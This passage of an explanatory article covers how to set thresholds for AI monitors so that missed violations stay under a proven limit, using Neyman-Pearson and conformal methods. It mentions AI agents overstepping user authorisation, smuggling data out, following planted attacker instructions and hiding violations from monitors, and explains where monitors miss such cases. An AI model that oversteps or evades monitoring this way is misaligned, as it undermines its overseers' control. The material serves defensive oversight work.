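# Setting AI monitor thresholds with guaranteed bounds on missed violations

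## What a monitor's threshold decides and what a guarantee can promise

An AI monitor reads another AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning, actions or internal activations and gives each item a numerical suspicion score. Companies run monitors because AI agents now do far more work than people could check by hand. To act on these scores, someone has to pick a threshold. The system flags every item that scores at or above it and clears the rest. A violation is an item that breaks the rule the monitor exists to enforce, according to a label the operator trusts. Unless the system flags everything, some violations may score below the threshold and be missed. Statisticians have developed several ways to choose the threshold so that the share of violations missed provably stays under a stated limit, even when the operator has only a few hundred labelled examples.

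Monitors differ a good deal in what they read. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic. The layers are, in order, activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that monitors a coding agent. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands and web requests the agent wants to carry out) and blocks dangerous calls before they run. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision.

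The step from score to decision can be very plain. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, have an external model rate the safety of a language model's output as it unfolds, and they raise an alarm the first time the rating crosses one fixed threshold. The alarm might halt the output, or it might escalate the case, which means passing it to a stronger or costlier judge such as a better model or a person. (Their scores run downward, with low values unsafe. Turned round so that a higher score is more suspicious, the rule is to flag the output as soon as any score reaches the threshold.)

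The operator also has to decide what counts as one item. This unit of decision may be a message, a tool call or a whole agent run. The choice changes every rate computed from it, because a run with many scored steps has many chances to set off an alarm.

### Misses against false alarms

Suppose a company monitors 100,000 agent runs, counting each whole run as one unit, and 500 of them are violations. At the company's threshold, the monitor misses 5% of the violations and flags 4% of the harmless runs. These rates give the following counts.

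| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Harmless runs | 3,980 | 95,520 | 99,500 |
| All runs | 4,455 | 95,545 | 100,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all items that are violations, here 0.5%. The *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the share of violations that the system clears, here 25 of 500, or 5%. Recall is one minus the miss rate. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the system flags, here 3,980 of 99,500, or 4%. The *omission rate* is the share of cleared items that are violations, here 25 of 95,545, or about one in 3,800.

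The miss rate and the omission rate are easy to confuse, and the omission rate nearly always looks better. This company could truthfully say that more than 99.97% of the runs it cleared were harmless. But 99.5% of all runs were harmless to begin with, so a monitor that flagged nothing would have an omission rate of only 0.5% while missing every violation. The omission rate also depends on the base rate. If violations became ten times as common and the monitor worked just as well on each kind of run, the miss rate would stay at 5%, but the omission rate would rise about tenfold, to 0.27%. To measure the omission rate, the company would have to audit its traffic, that is, arrange trusted checks of chosen runs, including ones the monitor cleared.

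The rarity of violations also makes almost nine in ten flags false, even though the false alarm rate is only 4%. Of the 4,455 flagged runs, only 475 are violations. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) makes the general point that when one class is much larger than the other, even a small false alarm rate can fill the list of detections with errors.

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the monitor catches some violations it would have missed but also flags more harmless runs. Raising it does the reverse. *SafetyDrift* (2026) shows this tradeoff for a monitor of AI agents by varying its threshold from 0.05 to 0.95. Low thresholds detected most violations but raised many false alarms, and high thresholds did the opposite. Between about 0.4 and 0.5, the monitor caught over 90% of violations with a false alarm rate under 15%. A 15% rate would mean about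 five false alarms on the 34 harmless runs in that test, and almost 15,000 on the company's 99,500.

Anthropic has published figures showing a similar trade-off between false alarms and misses in its coding-agent monitor. The first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to err on the side of blocking. It flagged 8.5% of actions in ordinary internal traffic and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user authorised. Adding a second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%. The trade-off here came from the wording of the instruction and the second stage rather than from a numerical threshold.

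The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real violations, of which about nine were missed. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. A limit on misses is hard to certify because real violations are scarce, which leaves few labelled examples to test on. The 10,000 ordinary actions in the same evaluation only help estimate the false alarm rate.

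### Why AUROC does not settle the threshold

Researchers usually summarise a monitor's quality by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of violations caught against the share of harmless items flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly drawn violation scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless item, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5.

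That definition doesn't involve a threshold, and two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the thresholds that matter. One monitor might rank 95% of violations above every harmless run and the remaining 5% below every harmless run, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. On the company's traffic, it could catch 475 violations with no false alarms, but it would have to flag all 99,500 harmless runs before catching any of the other 25. A second monitor might rank every violation above 95% of the harmless runs and below the other 5%, which also gives an AUROC of 0.95. It could catch all 500 violations with 4,975 false alarms, but it would catch none if the company could tolerate a false alarm rate of only 4%. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) makes the same point about fault detectors, that one AUROC value may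 correspond to several curves with different behaviour.

Real monitors can also have a high AUROC and still miss many positives at a particular threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calibrated thresholds for several activation monitors under a limit on false alarms rather than misses. On a test of whether an agent would carry out an attacker's planted instructions, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm limit. These two results are not directly comparable, because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts and the detections over groups of ten. The test also had two fewer positive cases than the minimum Gao had set. A clearer example is a monitor of high-stakes inputs that had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of the positives at its 5% setting.

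Choosing a monitor by AUROC can mean choosing the one that performs worse at the threshold in use. In an exploratory run on predicting whether a model would refuse a request, Gao changed the training objective to concentrate on the low-false-alarm end of the curve. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the threshold certified for 10% false alarms rose from 78% to 81%, and false alarms also fell.

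For this reason, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also measures recall at a 1% false alarm rate, which the paper treats as potentially more important than AUROC where monitoring is costly. An operator most concerned about misses instead needs to know the false alarm rate at the threshold that keeps misses to 5%, which requires a way to find that threshold.

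### The obvious rule and why it fails

Suppose the operator has a calibration set of 200 labelled violations that were not used in training the monitor. The highest miss rate the operator will accept is α (alpha), here 5%.

The obvious rule is to set the threshold at the eleventh lowest of the 200 scores, but the true miss rate is then more likely than not to exceed 5%. The true miss rate is the share of all violations of this sort that would score below the threshold, and it matters because the limit was meant for future violations. The measured miss rate is exactly 5%, since ten of the 200 scores fall below the threshold.

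To see why, let q be the score below which exactly 5% of all violations fall. The operator does not know q. A threshold at or below q keeps within the limit and a threshold above q breaks it. The eleventh-lowest calibration score lies above q exactly when ten or fewer of the 200 calibration violations fall below q. If the operator sampled them independently, each has a 5% chance of falling below q, so their number follows the binomial distribution with 200 trials and a mean of 10. Leaving ties aside,

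$$P(\text{true miss rate} > 5\%) = \sum_{j=0}^{10} \binom{200}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\,0.95^{\,200-j} \approx 0.58.$$

So the rule breaks the limit in about 58% of calibration sets. The calculation does not depend on what the monitor is or how good it is.

The excess is usually small, but in about 7% of calibration sets the true miss rate is above 8%. On the company's traffic, that means more than 40 missed runs instead of the planned 25. A larger calibration set makes these overshoots smaller but not rare, because a rule that targets the limit exactly will exceed it about half the time. With 2,000 violations and 100 of them below the threshold, the true miss rate is much closer to 5% but still above it slightly more than half the time.

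Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found the same thing by simulation. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each and applied the obvious rule to each with a 5% limit. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error within the limit. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the measured error over five parts of the data and which many practitioners would try next, did no better. The error they limited, which they call the "type I error", is whichever one the user most wants to limit. For a monitor with a limit on misses, that error is a missed violation.

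### Two kinds of guarantee

The remedy is to lower the threshold somewhat, by an amount that depends on which guarantee the operator wants. Two quite different statements are both called guarantees.

Under an *average guarantee*, the miss rate is at most α when averaged over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for guarantees of this type and includes the false negative rate among its examples. A *high-probability guarantee* adds a second number, δ (delta), which is the accepted probability that an unlucky calibration set leads to a threshold that breaks the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the threshold has a miss rate of at most α. With α and δ both at 5%, at least 95 in 100 operators who each collected their own 200 violations would get a threshold that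 keeps the limit.

The average guarantee rests on the weak assumption that the examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that exchangeable examples all have the same distribution but need not be independent. For example, names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable, even though each draw changes the odds for the next. *Independent sampling* from one fixed distribution, where no draw affects any other, is a special case of exchangeability.

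If the next violation is exchangeable with the 200 in the calibration set, it is equally likely to hold any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. Under the obvious rule, the monitor misses it if it ranks among the lowest eleven, which has a probability of 11/201, or about 5.5%. The obvious rule therefore narrowly fails the average test as well.

Moving the threshold down one place, so that nine of the 200 fall below it, lowers the chance of a miss to 10/201, just under 5%, and the average guarantee holds. By the same binomial sum as before, though, the true miss rate still exceeds 5% in about 45% of calibration sets, and the average stays under 5% only because other sets have lower miss rates. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the monitor for six months has only one calibration set, so no others can offset a high miss rate. A company that recalibrates hundreds of monitors,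 each on fresh examples, might reasonably care about the total across them. A high-probability guarantee at δ = 5% requires an even lower threshold, with only four of the 200 below it.

That extra safety brings more false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the high-probability version where a single violation has serious consequences and the operator has enough calibration examples, and they find that it gives a more conservative threshold and typically needs more data. Most of their experiments limit false alarms, but one limits misses instead, on mathematical problems where a wrong answer counts as the violation. The miss rate stayed within the chosen limit, but the false alarm rate was high when that limit was strict. No theorem about misses can rule out a high false alarm rate, because flagging every item meets any limit on the miss rate. Only a monitor whose scores separate violations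 from harmless items can meet a strict limit with few false alarms.

The high-probability guarantee also requires stronger assumptions about the data. Gao notes that exchangeability without independence is not enough for the usual bound of this kind, and *Learn then Bet* (2026) notes that exchangeability alone does not generally give a guarantee for the calibration set in hand. For example, if a red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) writes 200 violations from ten templates, the scores within each template will tend to rise and fall together, and the set may carry an amount of information closer to that of ten examples than of 200. The binomial sum, which treats the 200 violations as independent, would then make the threshold look much safer than it is.

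Both guarantees use only the violations, so they require future violations to resemble those in the calibration set. The base rate does not need to be stable. Harmless traffic can grow, shrink or change in character without affecting the limit on misses, although these changes can greatly change the number of false alarms.

### What neither guarantee covers

A 5% miss rate describes violations as a group, so the chance of catching a particular kind of violation may be much lower than 95%. Suppose 25 of the company's 500 violations are data thefts, and the monitor misses all of them but catches everything else. The miss rate is 5%, so the limit holds, but anyone using the agents to steal data goes undetected every time. Better calibration does not solve this problem in general. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives the corresponding result for conformal prediction, the family of methods behind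 the average guarantee. Coverage cannot be guaranteed for each input separately without degenerate answers. For a monitor, the degenerate answer is to flag everything.

Neither guarantee covers kinds of violation that are missing from the calibration set. The Anthropic pipeline that missed 17% of the real oversteps missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. An operator who calibrated on the synthetic attempts would have had a guarantee that was valid only for violations like those, and would have missed the real oversteps at about three times the rate measured in calibration. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that hardening the monitor cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, but warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

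The miss rate also counts every miss equally, however harmful it is. When Anthropic graded flagged coding sessions for harm, it used a scale from 0, for actions like overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace, to 10, for actions like leaking a company's entire source code. The company's 25 missed runs would count the same towards a limit on the miss rate whether they were all overwritten scratch files or included one source code leak.

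## Neyman-Pearson classification: a limit on misses that holds with high probability

Many rules keep the miss rate under 5%, including the rule of flagging everything, so the operator wants the one that does it with the fewest false alarms. Statisticians call this a Neyman-Pearson problem, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who solved an idealised version of it in 1933. The general form is to minimise one kind of error subject to a limit on the other. For a monitor it reads

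$$\text{minimise the false alarm rate} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{miss rate} \le \alpha .$$

The approach doesn't use the base rate or require the operator to say how many false alarms one missed violation is worth. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, recommend it for cases such as medical diagnosis, where people may not agree on that number or may think it wrong to set one.

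Papers on Neyman-Pearson classification label the class whose errors matter most as class 0. Here that class is the violations, so a type I error is a miss. Some papers on AI monitoring use the terms the other way round. Schirmer and colleagues, for example, call a false alarm a type I error and a missed unsafe output a type II error. Anyone who borrows a formula without checking which definition it uses may limit the wrong error.

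### The best rule when the distributions are known

Suppose the operator knew how often violations produce each input x the monitor might read, f_V(x), and how often harmless items produce it, f_H(x). The ratio f_V(x)/f_H(x) is the *likelihood ratio*. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best rule flags every input whose likelihood ratio is above some cut-off c and clears every input whose ratio is below it. If some inputs have a ratio of exactly c, the rule decides those cases at random. The cut-off and the odds of flagging those cases are chosen so that the miss rate is exactly α. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* sets out this use of randomness for the mirror-image problem, where the limit is on false alarms.

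Clearing an input x uses up some of the permitted misses, in proportion to f_V(x), and avoids some false alarms, in proportion to f_H(x). The operator avoids the most false alarms within the limit by first clearing the inputs with the lowest likelihood ratios, because they use up the fewest permitted misses for each false alarm avoided.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let φ\*(x) be the probability that the likelihood-ratio rule flags x, and let φ(x) be the same probability for any rival rule that respects the limit. Where f_V(x) is greater than c·f_H(x), φ\* is 1 and cannot be smaller than φ. Where it is less, φ\* is 0 and cannot be larger. So the product (φ\* − φ)(f_V − c·f_H) is never negative, and adding it up over all inputs gives

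$$(\text{recall}^* - \text{recall}) \;-\; c\,(\text{false alarm rate}^* - \text{false alarm rate}) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The likelihood-ratio rule's recall is exactly 1 − α and the rival's is at least 1 − α, so the first bracket is zero or negative. The second bracket must then also be zero or negative, so the rival has at least as many false alarms as the likelihood-ratio rule.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies the lemma to AI agents that use tools, where a monitor has to decide whether to block a proposed action before it takes effect. The lowest achievable false alarm rate is a convex function of the permitted miss rate, so each further cut in the miss rate raises the false alarm rate by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size.

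Nobody knows f_V and f_H for real agents, but the lemma still gives a reason to use a threshold. If a monitor's score rises whenever the likelihood ratio rises, some threshold on the score is the best rule available. A real monitor's score only roughly follows the likelihood ratio, so it will raise more false alarms than the ideal rule, but the operator can still guarantee a limit on misses.

### The umbrella algorithm

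Some earlier methods estimated the ratio of the two distributions directly, which is difficult when the inputs have many features. Tong and colleagues instead take a classifier's scores as given, and their guarantee comes entirely from how they choose the threshold. They call the method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score, from logistic regression to random forests. The method has six steps, which assume that higher scores are more suspicious.

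1. Split the labelled violations at random into two halves.
2. Train the monitor on the first half together with the labelled harmless items.
3. Score the second half, which contains n violations that played no part in the training.
4. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
5. From n, α and δ alone, work out r, the largest number of these violations that may score below the threshold.
6. Set the threshold at the next score in the list, number r + 1, and flag everything at or above it.

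A company that already has a trained monitor can skip the first two steps and calibrate on all its labelled violations, provided that none of them influenced the monitor, through training or otherwise. For example, if an engineer reads the calibration violations that a language-model monitor missed and rewrites its prompt to catch them, the monitor will probably score those violations higher than new ones of the same sort, and the threshold will be too high.

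Tong and colleagues also suggest repeating the random split several times and combining the resulting classifiers by vote. Their theorem covers only a single split, so their evidence for voting comes from simulations, where the limit held and the other error became smaller and less variable.

### Why the limit holds for any monitor

Step 5 generalises the binomial calculation that showed why the obvious rule fails. Let q be the highest threshold whose true miss rate is within α. The chosen threshold breaks the limit exactly when it lies above q. Since the chosen threshold is the calibration score in place r + 1, this happens exactly when r or fewer calibration violations score at or below q.

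Each calibration violation has a chance of at least α of scoring at or below q. (If the chance were smaller, the operator could raise the threshold slightly above q and still be within the limit, so q would not be the highest such threshold.) The violations are independent, so the number scoring at or below q follows a binomial distribution with n trials and a success probability of at least α. Therefore

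$$P(\text{true miss rate} > \alpha) \;\le\; P(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha) \le r) \;=\; \sum_{j=0}^{r} \binom{n}{j}\,\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

The operator picks the largest r that keeps the right-hand side at or below δ.

The argument uses only the order of the scores, so the bound is the same regardless of the scores' distribution or whether they are probabilities, ratings or the raw output of a probe. The argument also assumes that calibration violations are drawn independently from the same distribution as future ones, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Versions that allow the distribution to change need further assumptions.

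With 200 violations in the calibration set and α at 5%, allowing four to score below the threshold gives a failure probability of about 2.6%, and allowing five gives about 6.2%. At δ = 5%, the operator can therefore allow only four and must put the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. Conformal risk control would permit nine.

If no two violations ever have the same score, a violation's chance of scoring at or below q is exactly α and the bound is exact. Ties make the bound conservative. Suppose a language model rates each run from 0 to 10, and of the 200 calibration violations, three are rated below 3 and twelve are rated exactly 3. The fifth-lowest rating is 3, so the operator has to flag every run rated 3 or more, which misses only three calibration violations instead of the permitted four. Raising the threshold to 4 would miss fifteen.

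To remove the ties, the operator can add a random fraction between 0 and 1 to every rating, both in calibration and in use. This makes the bound exact, but two identical runs can then get different decisions. The guarantee also requires the operator to flag items that score exactly at the threshold. A system that flagged only ratings *above* 3 would miss all fifteen violations rated 3.

The theorem's predictions held in simulations. Tong and colleagues ran the umbrella algorithm on 1,000 simulated data sets, and at least 95% of its thresholds met a 5% limit. On the same data sets, the obvious rule and cross-validation had each exceeded that limit about half the time. They also read the threshold off an ROC curve computed from a separate data set. Every threshold chosen this way had a measured error of 5% or less, but about 30% of them had a true error above 5%. An operator who picks the threshold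 that just passes a test on fresh data can therefore still exceed the limit.

In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to classify molecules, where the serious error is to call a harmful compound safe. Without a calibrated threshold, the networks could exceed the limit on that error in 70% to 90% of repeated experiments, even when their overall accuracy was high. With thresholds from the umbrella algorithm, they stayed within the limit.

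### How many violations the operator needs

The strictest choice of r is zero, which puts the threshold at the lowest calibration score. The failure probability is then the chance that none of the n violations falls in the lowest α of the distribution, which is (1 − α)^n. This must be at most δ, so

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \;\ge\; \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)} .$$

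At δ = 5%, the operator needs at least 59 violations for a 5% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. With fewer, the only threshold valid for every possible score distribution is one that flags everything. Setting the threshold a little below the lowest observed violation score does not help, because the scores could be so spread out that hardly any violations fall between the threshold and that score.

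Anthropic's evaluation had 52 real oversteps, which would have been too few for a 5% limit on the miss rate even if its monitor had caught all of them. With 52 violations and δ = 5%, the lowest possible limit is about 5.6%.

A tighter limit (lower α) requires many more violations than extra confidence (lower δ). With both at 5%, the minimum is 59 violations. Cutting δ to 0.1% raises it to 135, while cutting α to 0.1% instead raises it to 2,995. An operator who is short of examples therefore gains more by relaxing α. Raising α to 10% lowers the minimum to 29, while raising δ to 10% lowers it only to 45.

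The minimum sample is valid, but a single low-scoring violation sets the threshold, which can cause many harmless runs to be flagged. Suppose the scores of violations and of harmless runs follow bell curves of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart. At α = δ = 5%, the median results would be as follows.

| Calibration violations | Allowed below the threshold | True miss rate | False alarm rate |
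|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 83 | 4.2% | 10% |
| Distribution known exactly | 5% of all violations | 5% | 9% |

Calibrating on 59 violations instead of 2,000 gives the company about 13,000 more false alarms on its 99,500 harmless runs. The monitor is the same in every row, but an operator with few examples has to set a lower threshold in case the sample is unrepresentative, and usually ends up with a miss rate far below the limit.

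Tong and colleagues had the same shortage of positive cases in an example using data from the Early Warning Project, which tries to predict state-led mass killings. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing, and after the split only 30 of those were available for choosing a threshold. At the δ = 10% they used, a 5% limit on misses needs 45 such observations. They suggested that a 20% limit on missed mass killings might be reasonable for a user who could tolerate false alarms on 40% of the other observations.

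They got that figure from a chart they call an NP-ROC band. For each possible threshold, the chart shows the miss rate an operator can certify with the calibration set, along with upper and lower bounds on the false alarm rate. This helps an operator who has no value of α in mind. But each bound applies to a threshold whose rank was fixed in advance. An operator who picks a point after looking at the band has used the calibration scores to choose the rank, and should certify the choice on fresh violations.

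Tong, Xia and their co-authors avoid the minimum sample size by assuming that the features of both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread and correlations. They then calculate the threshold from the estimated curves instead of from ranked scores. They were motivated by a lung cancer data set with only 31 patients in the class they wanted to protect, when the umbrella algorithm would have needed 59 held out from training. This approach seems risky for an AI monitor. The threshold depends on how many violations score very low, and with so few examples, that estimate comes almost entirely from the assumed curve. If a few agents hide their violations well, the scores of those violations may form a separate cluster that a bell curve would not predict.

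### Mislabelled examples

The theorem assumes that every calibration example is a violation. The usual estimate is that about 5% of labels in real data sets are wrong, and that many errors can make the threshold far too low. Suppose ten of the 200 calibration examples are harmless runs with typical harmless scores, well below nearly all the violations. The threshold is the fifth-lowest score, since four examples are allowed below it, and that score will probably belong to one of the ten harmless runs, near the middle of the harmless range. The monitor would then flag more than half of harmless traffic, or about 54,000 of the company's runs.

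Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, analysed this problem under a simple model of label noise. They assume that a share m₀ of the examples labelled as violations really are violations, as are a smaller share m₁ of the examples labelled harmless. The mislabelled examples in each group are a random draw from the other class, so a subtle violation is no more likely to be mislabelled than an obvious one.

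Under this model, the ordinary umbrella algorithm still keeps the true miss rate within the limit, but it is much stricter than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, the two classes' scores are two standard deviations apart and 15% of the labels in each group are wrong. A threshold that clears 5% of the items labelled as violations clears only about 0.6% of the real violations, and the false alarm rate is about 70%. With correct labels and the same 5% limit, the false alarm rate would be about 36%.

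The remedy is to estimate the gap and subtract it. At any threshold t, let B_V(t) be the share of labelled violations that score below t, and B_H(t) the share of labelled harmless items that do. Then

$$\text{labelled miss rate} - \text{true miss rate} \;=\; \frac{1-m_0}{m_0-m_1}\,\bigl(B_H(t) - B_V(t)\bigr).$$

The operator can estimate both shares from noisily labelled examples set aside for the purpose. For each candidate threshold, the adjusted algorithm subtracts the estimated gap from the certified upper limit on the labelled miss rate. It then keeps the highest threshold for which the result is at most α.

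The formula also needs m₀ and m₁, which the operator rarely knows. Any values used in their place must understate the noise, because overstating it makes the correction too large and lets too many violations through. Even unbiased estimates sometimes overstate the noise, and in Yao and colleagues' simulations they did not keep misses within the limit with the intended probability.

These figures cannot be estimated from the data alone. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) shows that different noise rates, combined with different true distributions, can produce exactly the same noisy data. The paper makes the noise rates estimable by assuming a particular form for the likelihood ratio, but its guarantee is weaker. The error stays within α plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows, so there is no firm limit at any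 particular sample size. With only a few hundred calibration violations, checking every label again is probably a better use of effort. Checking only the low scorers is not enough, because harmless items among the high scorers would still count towards n and could make r too large.

The assumption that labelling errors are random may be the weakest part of this work for AI monitors. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) makes the same assumption for a related family of methods and notes that, in a more general model, errors also depend on the input. Human and AI labellers will tend to overlook subtle violations, and the monitor may well give those same violations low scores. Such errors make the guarantee fail by letting the monitor miss more violations than the limit allows.

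Suppose the labeller overlooks 10% of violations and the monitor scores all of those below the threshold. The calibration set contains only the other 90%. If the threshold misses 5% of that 90%, the true miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. The operator would see nothing wrong, because the overlooked violations are labelled harmless.

### Separate limits for severe violations

Under a single limit on misses, missing a leaked code base counts the same as missing an overwritten scratch file. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data*, extended the umbrella algorithm to classes ranked by severity. Each class except the least severe has its own α and δ. The limits apply to under-classification, which means putting an item in a less severe class than its true one. They built the method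 to classify patients as severe, moderate or healthy.

A company could use it to sort agent runs into severe violations, which trigger an immediate alert to a person, lesser violations, which go into a review queue, and harmless runs. The first threshold decides which runs trigger the alert, and the company sets it by applying the ordinary binomial bound to a calibration set of severe violations. A severe violation sent to the review queue counts toward the limit on missed severe violations, just like one the system clears.

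A second score and threshold then divide the remaining runs between the queue and the harmless group. The ordinary bound would be valid here but stricter than necessary, because the first threshold has already caught some of the lesser violations. If 60% of lesser violations get past the first threshold and the limit for them is 10%, the second threshold can let through up to one in six of those that reach it. Wang and colleagues' algorithm makes this adjustment, with a margin for error in the estimated 60%. In simulations using logistic regression, the adjustment cut the share of the lowest class misclassified as the middle class from 8.2% to 4.6%.

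The same simulations show how far simpler methods can exceed the limit on misses. With 5% limits and δ = 5%, the Neyman-Pearson method gave an under-classification rate for the most severe class whose 95th percentile across repetitions was 4.5% to 4.8%, depending on the scoring method. When Wang and colleagues read the thresholds off ROC curves instead, the 95th percentile was 7.4% to 7.8%.

*HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides software for the method and tests it on more than three classes. Users can supply their own scoring functions, so a company could use the scores of a monitor it already has.

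An operator with one score and one threshold can protect the severe class more simply, by finding the threshold that each class of violation would need under its own limit and using the lowest. Lowering a threshold can only reduce misses, so every limit still holds with its own probability. This would also fix the monitor that met an overall 5% limit while missing all 25 data thefts, provided that the operator could calibrate on at least 59 labelled thefts for a 5% limit on thefts, or 299 for a 1% limit.

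## Conformal risk control: a limit on average misses and on graded harm

An operator who accepts a limit on the average miss rate, rather than a high-probability guarantee, can leave nine of 200 calibration violations below the threshold instead of four, and so gets fewer false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control*, by Angelopoulos, Bates, Fisch, Lei and Schuster, gives a rule for meeting such a limit. The rule works for any bounded measure of error that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so an operator can also use it to limit the average harm done by missed violations.

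### The rule and its proof

The *loss* on a violation is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the monitor did on it at a given threshold. For plain misses, the loss is 1 if the violation scores below the threshold and 0 if the system flags it. A stricter threshold here means a lower one, because it flags more. Let R̂(t) be the average loss of the n calibration violations at threshold t. The operator picks the highest t for which

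$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(t) + \frac{1}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha .$$

The left-hand side is what the average loss would be if the calibration set had one more violation, with the maximum loss of 1. If no threshold satisfies the condition, the operator flags everything.

The next violation's loss, averaged over calibration sets and next violations, is then at most α. The theorem's proof compares the operator's threshold with a threshold that nobody could compute in practice.

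1. Suppose the operator could see the next violation too. Pool it with the other n, and let t′ be the highest threshold at which the average loss of all n + 1 is at most α.
2. Shuffling the pool would not change t′, because an average does not depend on order.
3. Since the violations are exchangeable, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the one that comes next. The expected loss of the next violation at t′ is therefore the average over the pool, which is at most α.
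4. The operator's actual threshold is no higher than t′. The rule assumes a loss of 1 for the unseen violation, and its real loss cannot be larger, so any threshold that passes the rule also passes the test in step 1.
5. Lowering a threshold never raises the loss. The next violation's expected loss at the actual threshold is therefore no higher than at t′, so it is also at most α.

The argument does not require the violations to be independent, only exchangeable. It does need the loss to behave as step 5 says.

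The rule also keeps the average loss close to the permitted limit, α. If the violations are independent and ties have no effect, the average loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), and for plain misses at least α − 1/(n + 1). With 200 violations and a 5% limit, the average miss rate is therefore between 4.5% and 5%.

### Plain misses

For plain misses, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of calibration violations that score below the threshold. With n = 200 and α = 5%, k can be at most nine. The umbrella algorithm uses the same sorted list and differs only in how many violations it leaves below the threshold.

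The smallest usable calibration set is about a third of the size that the high-probability guarantee needs at δ = 5%. With no violations below the threshold, the condition is 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, which requires at least 19 violations for a 5% limit, 99 for a 1% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. A calibration set the size of Anthropic's 52 real oversteps would be too small for a 5% limit with high probability, but large enough for a 5% limit on average, even if one violation fell below the threshold.

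The reduction in false alarms can be large. In the earlier example with two bell curves three standard deviations apart, an operator with 200 violations would typically have a false alarm rate of 9% instead of 16%. For the company, that means about 6,500 fewer false alarms on its 99,500 harmless runs.

In exchange, the operator gives up assurance about the particular threshold they computed. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) starts from the exact distribution of the error rate for a threshold taken from sorted scores. If the violations are independent, their scores have no ties, and k of the n scores fall below the threshold, the true miss rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. When nine of 200 fall below, the mean is 4.98% and the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points. This distribution gives the 45% chance that the true miss rate exceeds the 5% limit.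 The rate exceeds 7.7% for about one calibration set in twenty.

Zwart's remedy is to move along the sorted list until this distribution gives the desired confidence. For misses, this gives the same answer as the umbrella algorithm, four in 200. Zwart also points out that operators observe a rate over a finite period, which adds variation. With nine of 200 below the threshold, a company that later encounters 500 violations should expect about 25 misses, with a standard deviation of nine. If it knew the true miss rate was exactly 5%, the standard deviation would be about five.

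Experiments show the same spread. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) tested an average guarantee on the factual accuracy of answers that several language models produced together. With α set at 10%, about 60% of individual data splits met the target, as expected for a guarantee that holds on average.

### Weighting misses by harm

The operator can give each violation a severity between 0 and 1, so that a leaked code base counts for more than an overwritten scratch file. The loss is that severity if the monitor misses the violation and 0 if the monitor flags it. Lowering the threshold still cannot raise the loss, so the theorem applies unchanged and now limits the average missed harm per violation.

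Suppose the company grades its 200 calibration violations for harm from 0 to 10 and wants to miss at most 0.2 points of harm per violation on average. Dividing the grades by 10 gives losses between 0 and 1 and a limit of α = 2%. In the original points, the rule adds 10 points for the unseen violation and requires

$$\frac{\text{missed harm in the calibration set} + 10}{201} \;\le\; 0.2 ,$$

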